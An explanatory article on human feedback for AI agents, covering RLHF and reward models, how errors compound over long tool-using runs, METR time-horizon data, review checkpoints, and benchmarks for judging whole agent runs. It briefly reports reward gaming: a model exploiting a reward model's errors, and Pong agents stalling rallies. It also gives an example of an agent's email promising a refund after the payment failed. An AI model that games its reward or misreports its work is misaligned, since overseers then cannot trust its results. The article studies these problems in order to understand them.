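# Human feedback for AI agents: from RLHF training to feedback during deployment

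## How RLHF works and what changes when the model is an agent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. After its initial training, a language model has only learned to predict the next piece of text, not to do what a user asks. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. RLHF uses many thousands of these choices to build an automatic scoring system, then trains the model to produce answers that score well.

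RLHF became well known through chat assistants, where a person asks and the model answers. Language models now also work as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and people approve, stop or correct their actions as they work. Some developers use those reactions to improve the model. Some human feedback therefore now comes after a model's release, though much of it still comes before.

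### From a preference to a trained model

The usual reference for the RLHF recipe is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three stages of building it. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers to get a sensible starting model. The model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which are two outputs for the same request with a label saying which one a person prefers. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so ranking takes little work per pair.

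From these pairs the team trained a reward model, which scores outputs in place of a person. It is a language model whose last layer puts out a single number, r, instead of text. The link between scores and human choices is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a customer asks whether a shop will take back a blender after 40 days. Answer A explains the rule and the exception for faulty goods, and the reward model scores it 1.5. Answer B just says no and scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose A. Training compares that prediction with the contractor's recorded choice. If the contractor chose A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the contractor chose B, the loss is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and the training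 step moves the two scores closer together.

Only the difference between the scores matters, so 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. An answer with a high reward is therefore better than the alternatives people saw, but it may still not be good. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model can learn from the label even when both answers in a pair are wrong.

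The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. The crowdworkers, who were not expected to check facts, often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A reward model trained on their choices reflects that lack of fact-checking.

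In the last stage people drop out of the loop. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model in small, bounded steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. PPO maximises

r(answer) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model. If the starting model would write an answer once in a thousand tries and the trained model writes it once in ten, the ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the answers the trained model writes. With β at 0.1, the penalty for this answer is 0.46 points, which its reward has to make up.

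RLHF includes the KL penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their preference pairs in half and training a reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the independent one, because the language model had begun to exploit its errors. How much the KL penalty helps against this is less clear than its standard use suggests. Bai and colleagues set its weight at 0.001, so it usually lowered the reward by less than a tenth of a point, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

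The procedure worked well for its intended purpose. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

### From one answer to a run of actions

In InstructGPT's training, the model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The response doesn't affect which prompt the model receives next.

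An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool call is one action outside the model's own text, such as running a command or sending an email, and the result comes back to the model before it chooses the next one. The trajectory is the full record of one run: messages, tool calls and tool results. Take a customer who writes to a shop that a blender arrived with a cracked jug and asks for the money back. The shop's agent might make ten tool calls:

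1. look up the customer's account
2. open the order
3. load the customer's photo of the damage
4. fetch the refund policy
5. check the delivery date with the carrier
6. search for earlier refund claims
7. calculate the amount
8. send the refund through the payment system
9. mark the order as refunded
10. email the customer

RLHF with preference pairs that compare single answers suits call 10, the email, but not much else in the run. A contractor could sensibly pick the clearer of two email drafts even though call 8 sent the refund to an expired card. To judge the whole run, the contractor has to read all ten calls and their results and know the refund policy.

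Collecting a pair of runs to compare is also harder with an agent. A chatbot can safely answer the same question twice, but an agent that handles the same live complaint twice pays the customer twice. The developer has to either build a copy of the shop's systems for practice runs or settle for a judgment of a single run with nothing to compare it to. Training also has to divide a single final score among ten calls, of which perhaps one was wrong and several more went wrong because of it. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

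Researchers were using human feedback to address the credit assignment problem long before chatbots. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had a trainer watch a learning program and signal approval or disapproval as it acted. Their system, TAMER, fits a model that predicts how strongly the trainer would approve of each possible action in a given situation, and the program takes the action with the highest prediction. This removes much of the credit assignment problem, because the trainer already has the long-term consequences in mind and reacts within moments of the action. It requires an attentive trainer and a task slow enough to follow. In Knox and Stone's experience, several seconds between steps were enough, but several steps per second were too fast. When the trainer gave no signal, TAMER learned nothing from that step, since the trainer might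 have looked away or left. That choice also seems wise for anyone collecting reactions from users today.

Supervising every step live is impractical when an agent needs thousands of hours of practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with a reward model. People watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The reward model learned from these choices using the formula above, with the reward added up over all the steps in a clip. Meanwhile, the agent kept practising, using the latest version of the reward model. People saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. Another experiment used 900 comparisons, collected in under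 an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips.

The most telling result for later debates came from taking something away. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, results were poor. In the video game Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. As the agent improved it reached situations that the early clips had never shown, and there the reward model's scores were unreliable. The team concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. (The clips had their own limits. In the game Q*bert the agent never got past the first level on real human feedback, perhaps because a second or two of play was too confusing to judge.)

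When researchers turned to language models, they moved away from all this for good reasons. People can compare text quickly, and the model's answers don't act on the world. Researchers first applied the 2017 method to text summaries, and InstructGPT then extended it to requests of all kinds, with one answer per episode. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the cycle of comparing and training could repeat indefinitely, but most of their comparisons used outputs from the early, supervised version of the model.

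Bai and colleagues returned to repeated rounds of feedback and training. For about five weeks, they gave crowdworkers a new model roughly every week, collected comparisons of its answers, and retrained both the reward model and the language model on the growing dataset. They wanted more labels on very good answers, where the reward model was weakest. Such answers are hard to tell apart. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of the comparisons from the oldest models but only 67% of those from the newest. To check that the gain did not come only from having more data, they trained two models on datasets of equal size, one with only old comparisons and one with a mix of old and new. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mix.

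On-policy data is data produced by the same model version that is being trained. Lambert describes how companies still buy it, in a looser sense that includes data from close relatives of the current model. Vendors deliver labelled pairs in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks, and even a small contract costs around half a million dollars. Frequent human feedback is therefore not new in RLHF. But the people in Bai and colleagues' loop were paid to hold conversations, and the weekly model was a research version that no customers relied on.

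### What trains agents in 2026

Human preference pairs are now one of several sources of reward. The most prominent of the others is the verifiable reward, where a program checks the outcome, such as whether code passes its unit tests or the answer to a maths problem matches the known solution. *RubricHub* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier reliance on human comparisons and notes that it requires tasks with a clear right answer.

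For agents, the check usually needs a safe place to run. Developers build simulated environments, often as containers, which are sealed-off software set-ups that a program can start and throw away. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) cites Harbor, a framework for evaluating and optimising agents in such containers. For the refund agent, a developer could set up a mock shop with invented customers, let the agent work through a complaint, and then have a program check the mock payment system to see whether exactly one refund went out, for the right amount, to the right card. The agent can practise this a hundred thousand times without a person reading a single trajectory, and the problem of paying twice disappears.

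Developers use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, to assess what a database query can't check, such as whether the email was clear or whether the agent should have asked for a second photo. A language model acting as judge marks the output on each criterion, and the training code combines the marks into one reward. This extends automatic training to tasks with no single correct result, but the reward is only as good as the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes in its survey of these methods. The criteria can also be wrong, as *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) notes. It describes one system, DR Tulu, that revises its rubrics during training as new information appears. A fourth source is AI feedback, where a model chooses between two outputs in place of a person.

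Some newer methods still use human preference data as their target. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from human preference pairs and has a model write the criteria that would explain the choices. It applies this to image generation, but the idea is not specific to images. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues for expressing preferences as criteria that people can read and edit rather than as one opaque number. It still measures success by agreement with human preferences, averaging 89.4 across four benchmarks, 5.1 points above the best open reward model of the older kind.

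The large developers also still pay for human choices. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers it hires through data platforms, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Public information doesn't show how much those choices affect the final model, so claims that human feedback has left training, or still dominates it, are guesses. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose.

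### What feedback is for after release

All the methods so far rely on a stand-in for the person the model will serve. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had not written most of the prompts and could only infer what the user wanted. Deployment-time feedback, meaning human judgement on an agent's real work after release, comes from someone who has a stake in the task or can at least see the real case.

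Human feedback has two uses, and treating them as one causes much confusion. One use is to correct the current run. Suppose the shop has a supervisor approve every payment, and in call 8 the agent proposes to refund the blender but not the delivery charge. The supervisor rejects the call and types the right amount, and the agent refunds that amount instead. The feedback has corrected the run even if the shop deletes the record that evening.

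Feedback can also improve later runs, but only if someone keeps the correction and uses it. They can add a line about delivery charges to the agent's instructions, add the case to a test set, or use it to train the model, either in the next scheduled round or, as a few developers do, while the product is in use. This feedback can arrive weeks after the run, whereas feedback meant to steer a run has to arrive before the refund is paid. But it has to hold for other customers too, not just this one. If the supervisor rejects a refund without explaining why, developers can't tell whether the amount, the card or the decision to refund at all was wrong. An approval is even weaker evidence because the supervisor may have clicked through without checking everything, the same doubt that led Knox and Stone to learn nothing from silence.

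Chat products have long collected feedback that can be used for training. Users click thumbs up or down, or choose between two answers. Lambert adds that, depending on the product, the choice may go into training or may only be used to compare models. A rating on a finished answer comes too late to steer that answer, but a click in the middle of an agent's run can both steer the run and provide training data.

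The best source on how organisations use human judgement on working agents is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. They found that 68% of systems run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, 70% rely on prompting off-the-shelf models without changing the weights, and 74% depend primarily on human evaluation.

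The figures come from three groups. The first is based on 60 survey answers, and 47% of the systems stopped in under five steps. The ten-call refund would fall right at the first figure's cutoff. The 70% is 14 of the 20 teams interviewed. The 74% comes from 31 respondents who could tick several methods, and 52% ticked evaluation by a language model, so "primarily" is a little too strong. The sample also leans towards the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the numbers as fixed rates in a fast-moving field, and the newest answers are now more than a year old.

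With those caveats, the survey shows the first job in daily use. Teams keep runs short because reliability is their main concern, and 16 of the 20 had the agent follow a predefined workflow. In one case, the agent diagnoses faults in running software and recommends a fix, which an engineer carries out. Systems that face outside customers often require a person's approval at critical steps.

The second job looked quite unlike RLHF. Several teams built sets of questions with known good answers, collected users' interactions, and had experts extend the sets over time. People wrote or revised most of the prompts by hand. Only one of the 20 teams, working on scientific discovery, used a model trained by reinforcement learning. The others had a practical reason to avoid tuning, since a team that has tuned one base model has to pay for the tuning again when the provider releases a new one.

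## Why errors add up over many tool calls

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed limited their agents to ten steps or fewer, because reliability was their main worry. Much of that caution is justified, since one wrong step can spoil the result and the chance of making one grows with each step. An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most of its long tasks.

### Success over many steps

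Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p. The probability is the same at every step, earlier steps don't affect it, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and a run of t steps succeeds with probability

p^t.

If each call succeeds with probability p = 0.99, all ten calls in the blender refund succeed about 90% of the time. A run of 50 calls succeeds about 61% of the time.

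The same formula gives the longest run an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^t equal to s and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length.

| Step accuracy p | Success over 50 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8% | 14 | 2 |
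| 0.99 | 61% | 69 | 10 |
| 0.995 | 78% | 138 | 21 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 693 | 105 |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% lengthens the horizon from about 69 steps to 138, and raising it to 99.75% doubles the horizon again. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can appear to slow on a benchmark of short tasks while the length of task a model can finish is still growing exponentially.

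Small differences in accuracy between agents are hard to detect from feedback on single steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right makes one mistake in 100 steps on average, and one that gets 99.5% right makes one in 200. To tell them apart by the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power), an evaluator would have to judge about 4,700 steps from each agent. On runs of 69 steps, the first agent succeeds half the time and the second 71% of the time, so the evaluator needs to judge the results of only about 80 runs from each, although those runs contain more steps in total.

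The model's assumptions are all doubtful. Some steps are harder than others, and agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. A mistake can also make the next one more likely, which would make p^t too high.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so easy that failures had to come from its length. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one word and has to look up the number and add it to a running total. It doesn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

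The tested models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and answered directly, without reasoning first. All but the two smallest did the first addition almost perfectly. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the horizon formula, its average accuracy per step was at most about 95.5%, so accuracy on the first step was a poor predictor of accuracy on later steps.

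Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so inherited errors don't explain the drop. Either long inputs reduce accuracy whatever they contain, or models continue the pattern of their own earlier mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with length, and those above 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history,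 but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. This is likely because language models learn to produce probable continuations of a text, and a page of wrong sums will probably continue with another wrong sum.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were largely unaffected. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results rather than continue a pattern. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh.

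Other remedies were less convincing. Non-thinking models improved when the team showed them only the most recent turns, but this works because those turns contain everything needed to update a running total. An agent handling a refund may still need the policy it read at call 4. The team also told models to recheck their earlier answers. The Gemma3 models improved at first but then filled their context windows, while the Qwen3 thinking models often made errors while rechecking.

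Thinking also let models do much more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176 at a success rate of at least 80%, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the horizon formula holds here, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 additions.

Sinha and colleagues observed self-conditioning in these 2025 models and don't present it as a fixed property of language models. Agents now commonly reason before they act, so the effect may be weaker today. Handling a refund is also more complicated than keeping a running total. The team reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one failed run, a shopping agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These counts are only suggestive,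 since an agent may also repeat itself because it has found nothing better to try.

### Why feedback on the agent's own runs matters

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the standard analysis of how much damage such chains of mistakes can do in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. Their learner trains only on situations the expert got into, and in those situations it picks the wrong action with probability ε. When it acts alone, one mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went. Its training gives no guarantee about what it does there, so in the worst case every remaining step is wrong.

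Take a run of T steps. A first mistake at step 1 can spoil all T steps, a first mistake at step 2 can spoil T − 1, and so on. Each of these has a probability of about ε at most, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is on the order of εT². With ε at 0.01, that allows about 13 wrong steps in a run of 50 and about 50 in a run of 100. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the possible damage.

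In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, and the expert records the right action for each situation the learner reaches. The learner then retrains on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In a kart-racing game, a program that only copied a human player's laps kept falling off the track, no matter how many laps it trained on. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

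DAgger reduces the loss to about uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a step or so, u is close to 1 and a run of 50 steps loses about half a step instead of 13. If a single wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u grows with T and the loss returns to εT². The result also requires the expert to label enough rounds, with more needed for longer runs, and the learner to be capable of a low error rate across all the situations collected, including the strange ones its own actions led to.

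This is the formal case for feedback on an agent's own runs. The example answers that contractors wrote for InstructGPT correspond to the expert's laps. When the shop's supervisor rejects a refund and types the right amount, the supervisor labels a situation that the agent reached by itself, as DAgger's expert does. The correction also eases the credit assignment problem, because it applies to a single step. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers increasingly build signals for individual steps.

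Under the theory, the feedback can come from practice before release as well as from real customers. An agent practising in a mock shop also gets into situations caused by its own earlier actions, and a program or a paid expert can judge how it handles them. Live runs add situations that the mock shop's designers didn't think of.

### How fast success falls on real tasks

The best data on longer tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has agents attempt the same tasks. *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, May 2025) fitted these data with a version of p^t that counts minutes of human working time instead of steps. This model assumes a constant hazard rate, which means an agent that hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the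 next minute.

A constant hazard gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive element. If T50 is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success on a task of length t is

0.5^(t/T50).

If an agent's failure rate is constant over the length of a task, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a T50 of 59 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing tasks of that length. The constant-rate formula predicts an 80% horizon, the task length it can complete 80% of the time, of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and the difference is within the noise. The formula also predicts a 99% horizon of 51 seconds, about one seventieth of T50.

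People did not fit the pattern. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, it should fall to about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, rather than the 6.25% Ord gives. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but Ord pointed out that the human curve pools people of different ability. The success rate of such a group falls more slowly than a constant half-life predicts, even if each person has one.

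Gus Hamilton then refitted the data with a Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change with task length. It adds one number, k, to the formula:

0.5^((t/T50)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's model, and when k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, giving k as about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what those values imply for three workers with the same T50.

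| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T50 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times T50 | 6% | 20% | 31% |

If the hazard falls as a task goes on, an agent is more likely to finish long tasks than a constant hazard would predict, and less likely to finish short ones. The difference matters most when high reliability is needed. For an agent with a T50 of 12 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while the Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives 37 seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. As Ord concludes, nobody knows how long a task can be before an agent's reliability drops below 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% figure, because measuring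 one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

A falling hazard seems to contradict self-conditioning, which should make failure more likely as a run goes on. But the data show only whether the task succeeded, not when a run went wrong. Hamilton and Ord inferred the hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. There is good evidence of such a mixture. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every step carried the same independent risk, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. Much of the failure therefore depends on which task the agent gets, and running it again won't help with the third it failed every time.

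Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a fixed relationship between a task's difficulty and the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

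### How long a task agents can finish now

METR calls T50 the 50% time horizon. It doesn't measure how long an agent can run, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The horizon has grown quickly, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a little over two hours for GPT-5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

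On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to The Information's account of it, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In terms of p^t, extending the horizon from one hour to 40 means cutting the error rate per unit of work to about a fortieth.

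The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

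The horizons may not carry over to everyday work. METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained and scorable by a program, and it found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

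*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of models' time horizons (the length of task they can complete) on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. The exact ratios are unreliable because the METR-scale estimates were extrapolated from another index and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, a gap that large is hard to attribute to noise, and agents on real work probably need checking much sooner than METR's headline figures suggest.

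Agents still need checks as their horizons grow, because people give more capable agents longer tasks. An agent working at its 50% horizon fails half the time whether that horizon is an hour or a week, and a late failure in a longer task wastes more work.

### What a review point adds

At a review point, a person or a classifier checks the agent's work before the run continues. The check's value depends heavily on the catch rate, the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops.

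Take the 50-step run at p = 0.99 again, with a check after every 10 steps. The agent gets through 10 steps without a mistake with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904, and so makes at least one mistake with probability 0.096. Suppose the reviewer catches a faulty block with probability c and repairs it completely. The work is then sound after the check with probability

0.904 + 0.096 × c.

With c at 0.8, each block is sound with probability 0.981. The run has five such blocks, and 0.981^5 is about 0.91, so review raises the success rate from 61% to 91%. With c at 0.14, each block is sound with probability 0.918 and the whole run succeeds only about 65% of the time, so the five interruptions add four percentage points. Which figure is more realistic depends on how many errors people actually catch, which this calculation can't determine.

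In this model, the number of checks hardly matters. A single check at the end with a catch rate of 0.8 gives 92%, and a check after every step gives 90%. This result follows from assumptions that are not quite true. They are that the reviewer is as attentive after 50 steps as after one, that an error is just as easy to catch when later steps have buried it, and that repairing it takes no effort however much the agent has built on it. The model also assumes that false alarms do no harm and that the agent is as accurate after a repair as before. In practice, somebody who has to read 50 tool calls at the end will probably miss more than somebody who reads ten, and redoing ten steps takes less work than redoing 50. For models that self-condition, an early repair has a further benefit if it removes the mistake from the history the model reads.

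The most important assumption is that a caught error can be repaired. Reviewers can undo a wrong line in a draft, but they can't unsend an email, and they may not be able to recover a payment sent to the wrong person. Suppose one step in each block of ten is irreversible and the check comes after it. Even a reviewer who catches every error can't raise the success rate above 0.99^5, or about 95%, because the agent has to get all five irreversible steps right unaided. The real limit is lower, since an agent can carry out an irreversible step correctly but base it on an earlier mistake. If it misreads the refund policy at call 4, the payment system will send the wrong amount at call 8. A check just before call 8 can still stop the payment, but a check after call 10 finds the error only after the money has gone.

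## Why reward models trained on short answers misjudge long runs

A check before call 8 only helps if the checker can detect that the refund is wrong. In training, the checker is usually a reward model or a language model acting as judge. Most reward models learned from preferences between single answers. Even the best automatic judges pick the better of two full runs only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these errors come from the short training examples. Others come from the people whose judgements the models learn from, and longer examples won't fix those.

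### One score for a whole run

Suppose a 50-step run ends in a wrong refund and gets the label "failed". That label is one yes-or-no answer, but finding one faulty step among 50 takes about six, since five can only separate 32 possibilities.

Common training algorithms don't look for the faulty step at all. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a popular alternative to PPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each run gets the score

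A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four of eight runs succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each successful run a score of +1 and each failed run −1. Every step in a run gets that run's score. If a failed run has 50 steps and only one was wrong, training makes all 50 less likely, including the 49 that were right.

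Over many runs this partly averages out, because good steps are more common in successful runs, but the averaging is slow if the agent is unreliable. If each step is right with probability 0.95 and one mistake ruins the run, a 50-step run in which call 8 is correct still fails 92% of the time because of a mistake in the other 49 steps.

Real runs are mixed in the same way. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 agent runs drawn from four existing benchmarks, with expert labels for all 8,509 steps.

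| Tasks | Correct steps in failed runs | Wrong steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several lookups) | 26% | 14% |
| GAIA (web research) | 27% | 12% |
| BFCL (function calls over several turns) | 64% | 4% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 47% | 8% |

The experts also marked a step as wrong if its only fault was relying on an earlier mistake, so the share of steps that introduce a new mistake is even lower.

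Small mistakes in good runs are especially hard to train away. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 post about the company's coding model, gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on. One bad call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, so training does little to discourage it.

A reward model trained on short answers is suited to judging only the final email of a run, in which the agent may politely promise money even though the payment failed at call 8. The reward model can't detect this from the email alone. Given the whole run, it has to compare the email with a tool result thousands of tokens earlier, and its training data of paired single answers contains no such comparisons.

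### Testing reward models on whole runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a test of this skill with 1,171 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools, and the reward model has to pick the better one. The tasks cover planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests and coping when no available tool fits.

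The team took tasks from Toucan, an existing collection of tool-using runs, and had several models attempt each task repeatedly. These attempts, including the models' own mistakes, make up about 70% of the runs in the benchmark. Most of the rest are good runs that the team deliberately damaged to create bad runs that are hard to spot, known as hard negatives. Some of the damage followed fixed rules, such as dropping a budget limit or repeating a call that had just failed. For subtler damage, a language model added a single flaw to the text the user sees in a top-scoring run, leaving the tool calls and results unchanged. The team also balanced the pairs for length, so that preferring the longer run wouldn't help. This worked except in the safety pairs, where the bad runs average nearly twice the length of the good ones.

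Language models supplied the labels. Each run received three scores from 1 to 5 against a written rubric, and the team took the median. A separate check compared the two runs directly. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, ranged from 0.71 on planning to 0.86 on safety refusals. κ is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. With two equally likely choices, 0.71 and 0.86 correspond to agreement on about 86% and 93% of pairs. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so people with a good rubric can apparently judge whole runs at least as consistently as chat answers. But these κ values don't measure how well the two people agreed with the language models' labels.

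Wang and colleagues tested two main kinds of evaluator. Scalar reward models, the kind that RLHF normally uses, scored each run separately. General language models acting as judges read both runs and chose one, then chose again with the order swapped. The table shows some of the results as percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Evaluator | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusal | No suitable tool | Average of all seven categories |
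|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (judge) | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (judge) | 47.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 (judge) | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (scalar) | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 66.5 |

Qwen-Plus had the best average, 69.96%, though a version of it had generated some of the runs. The largest scalar model scored within a point of it, so the scalar format is probably not the obstacle. Scores varied widely by task. GPT-5 was the best judge of safety refusals but did no better than guessing on hard multi-turn planning.

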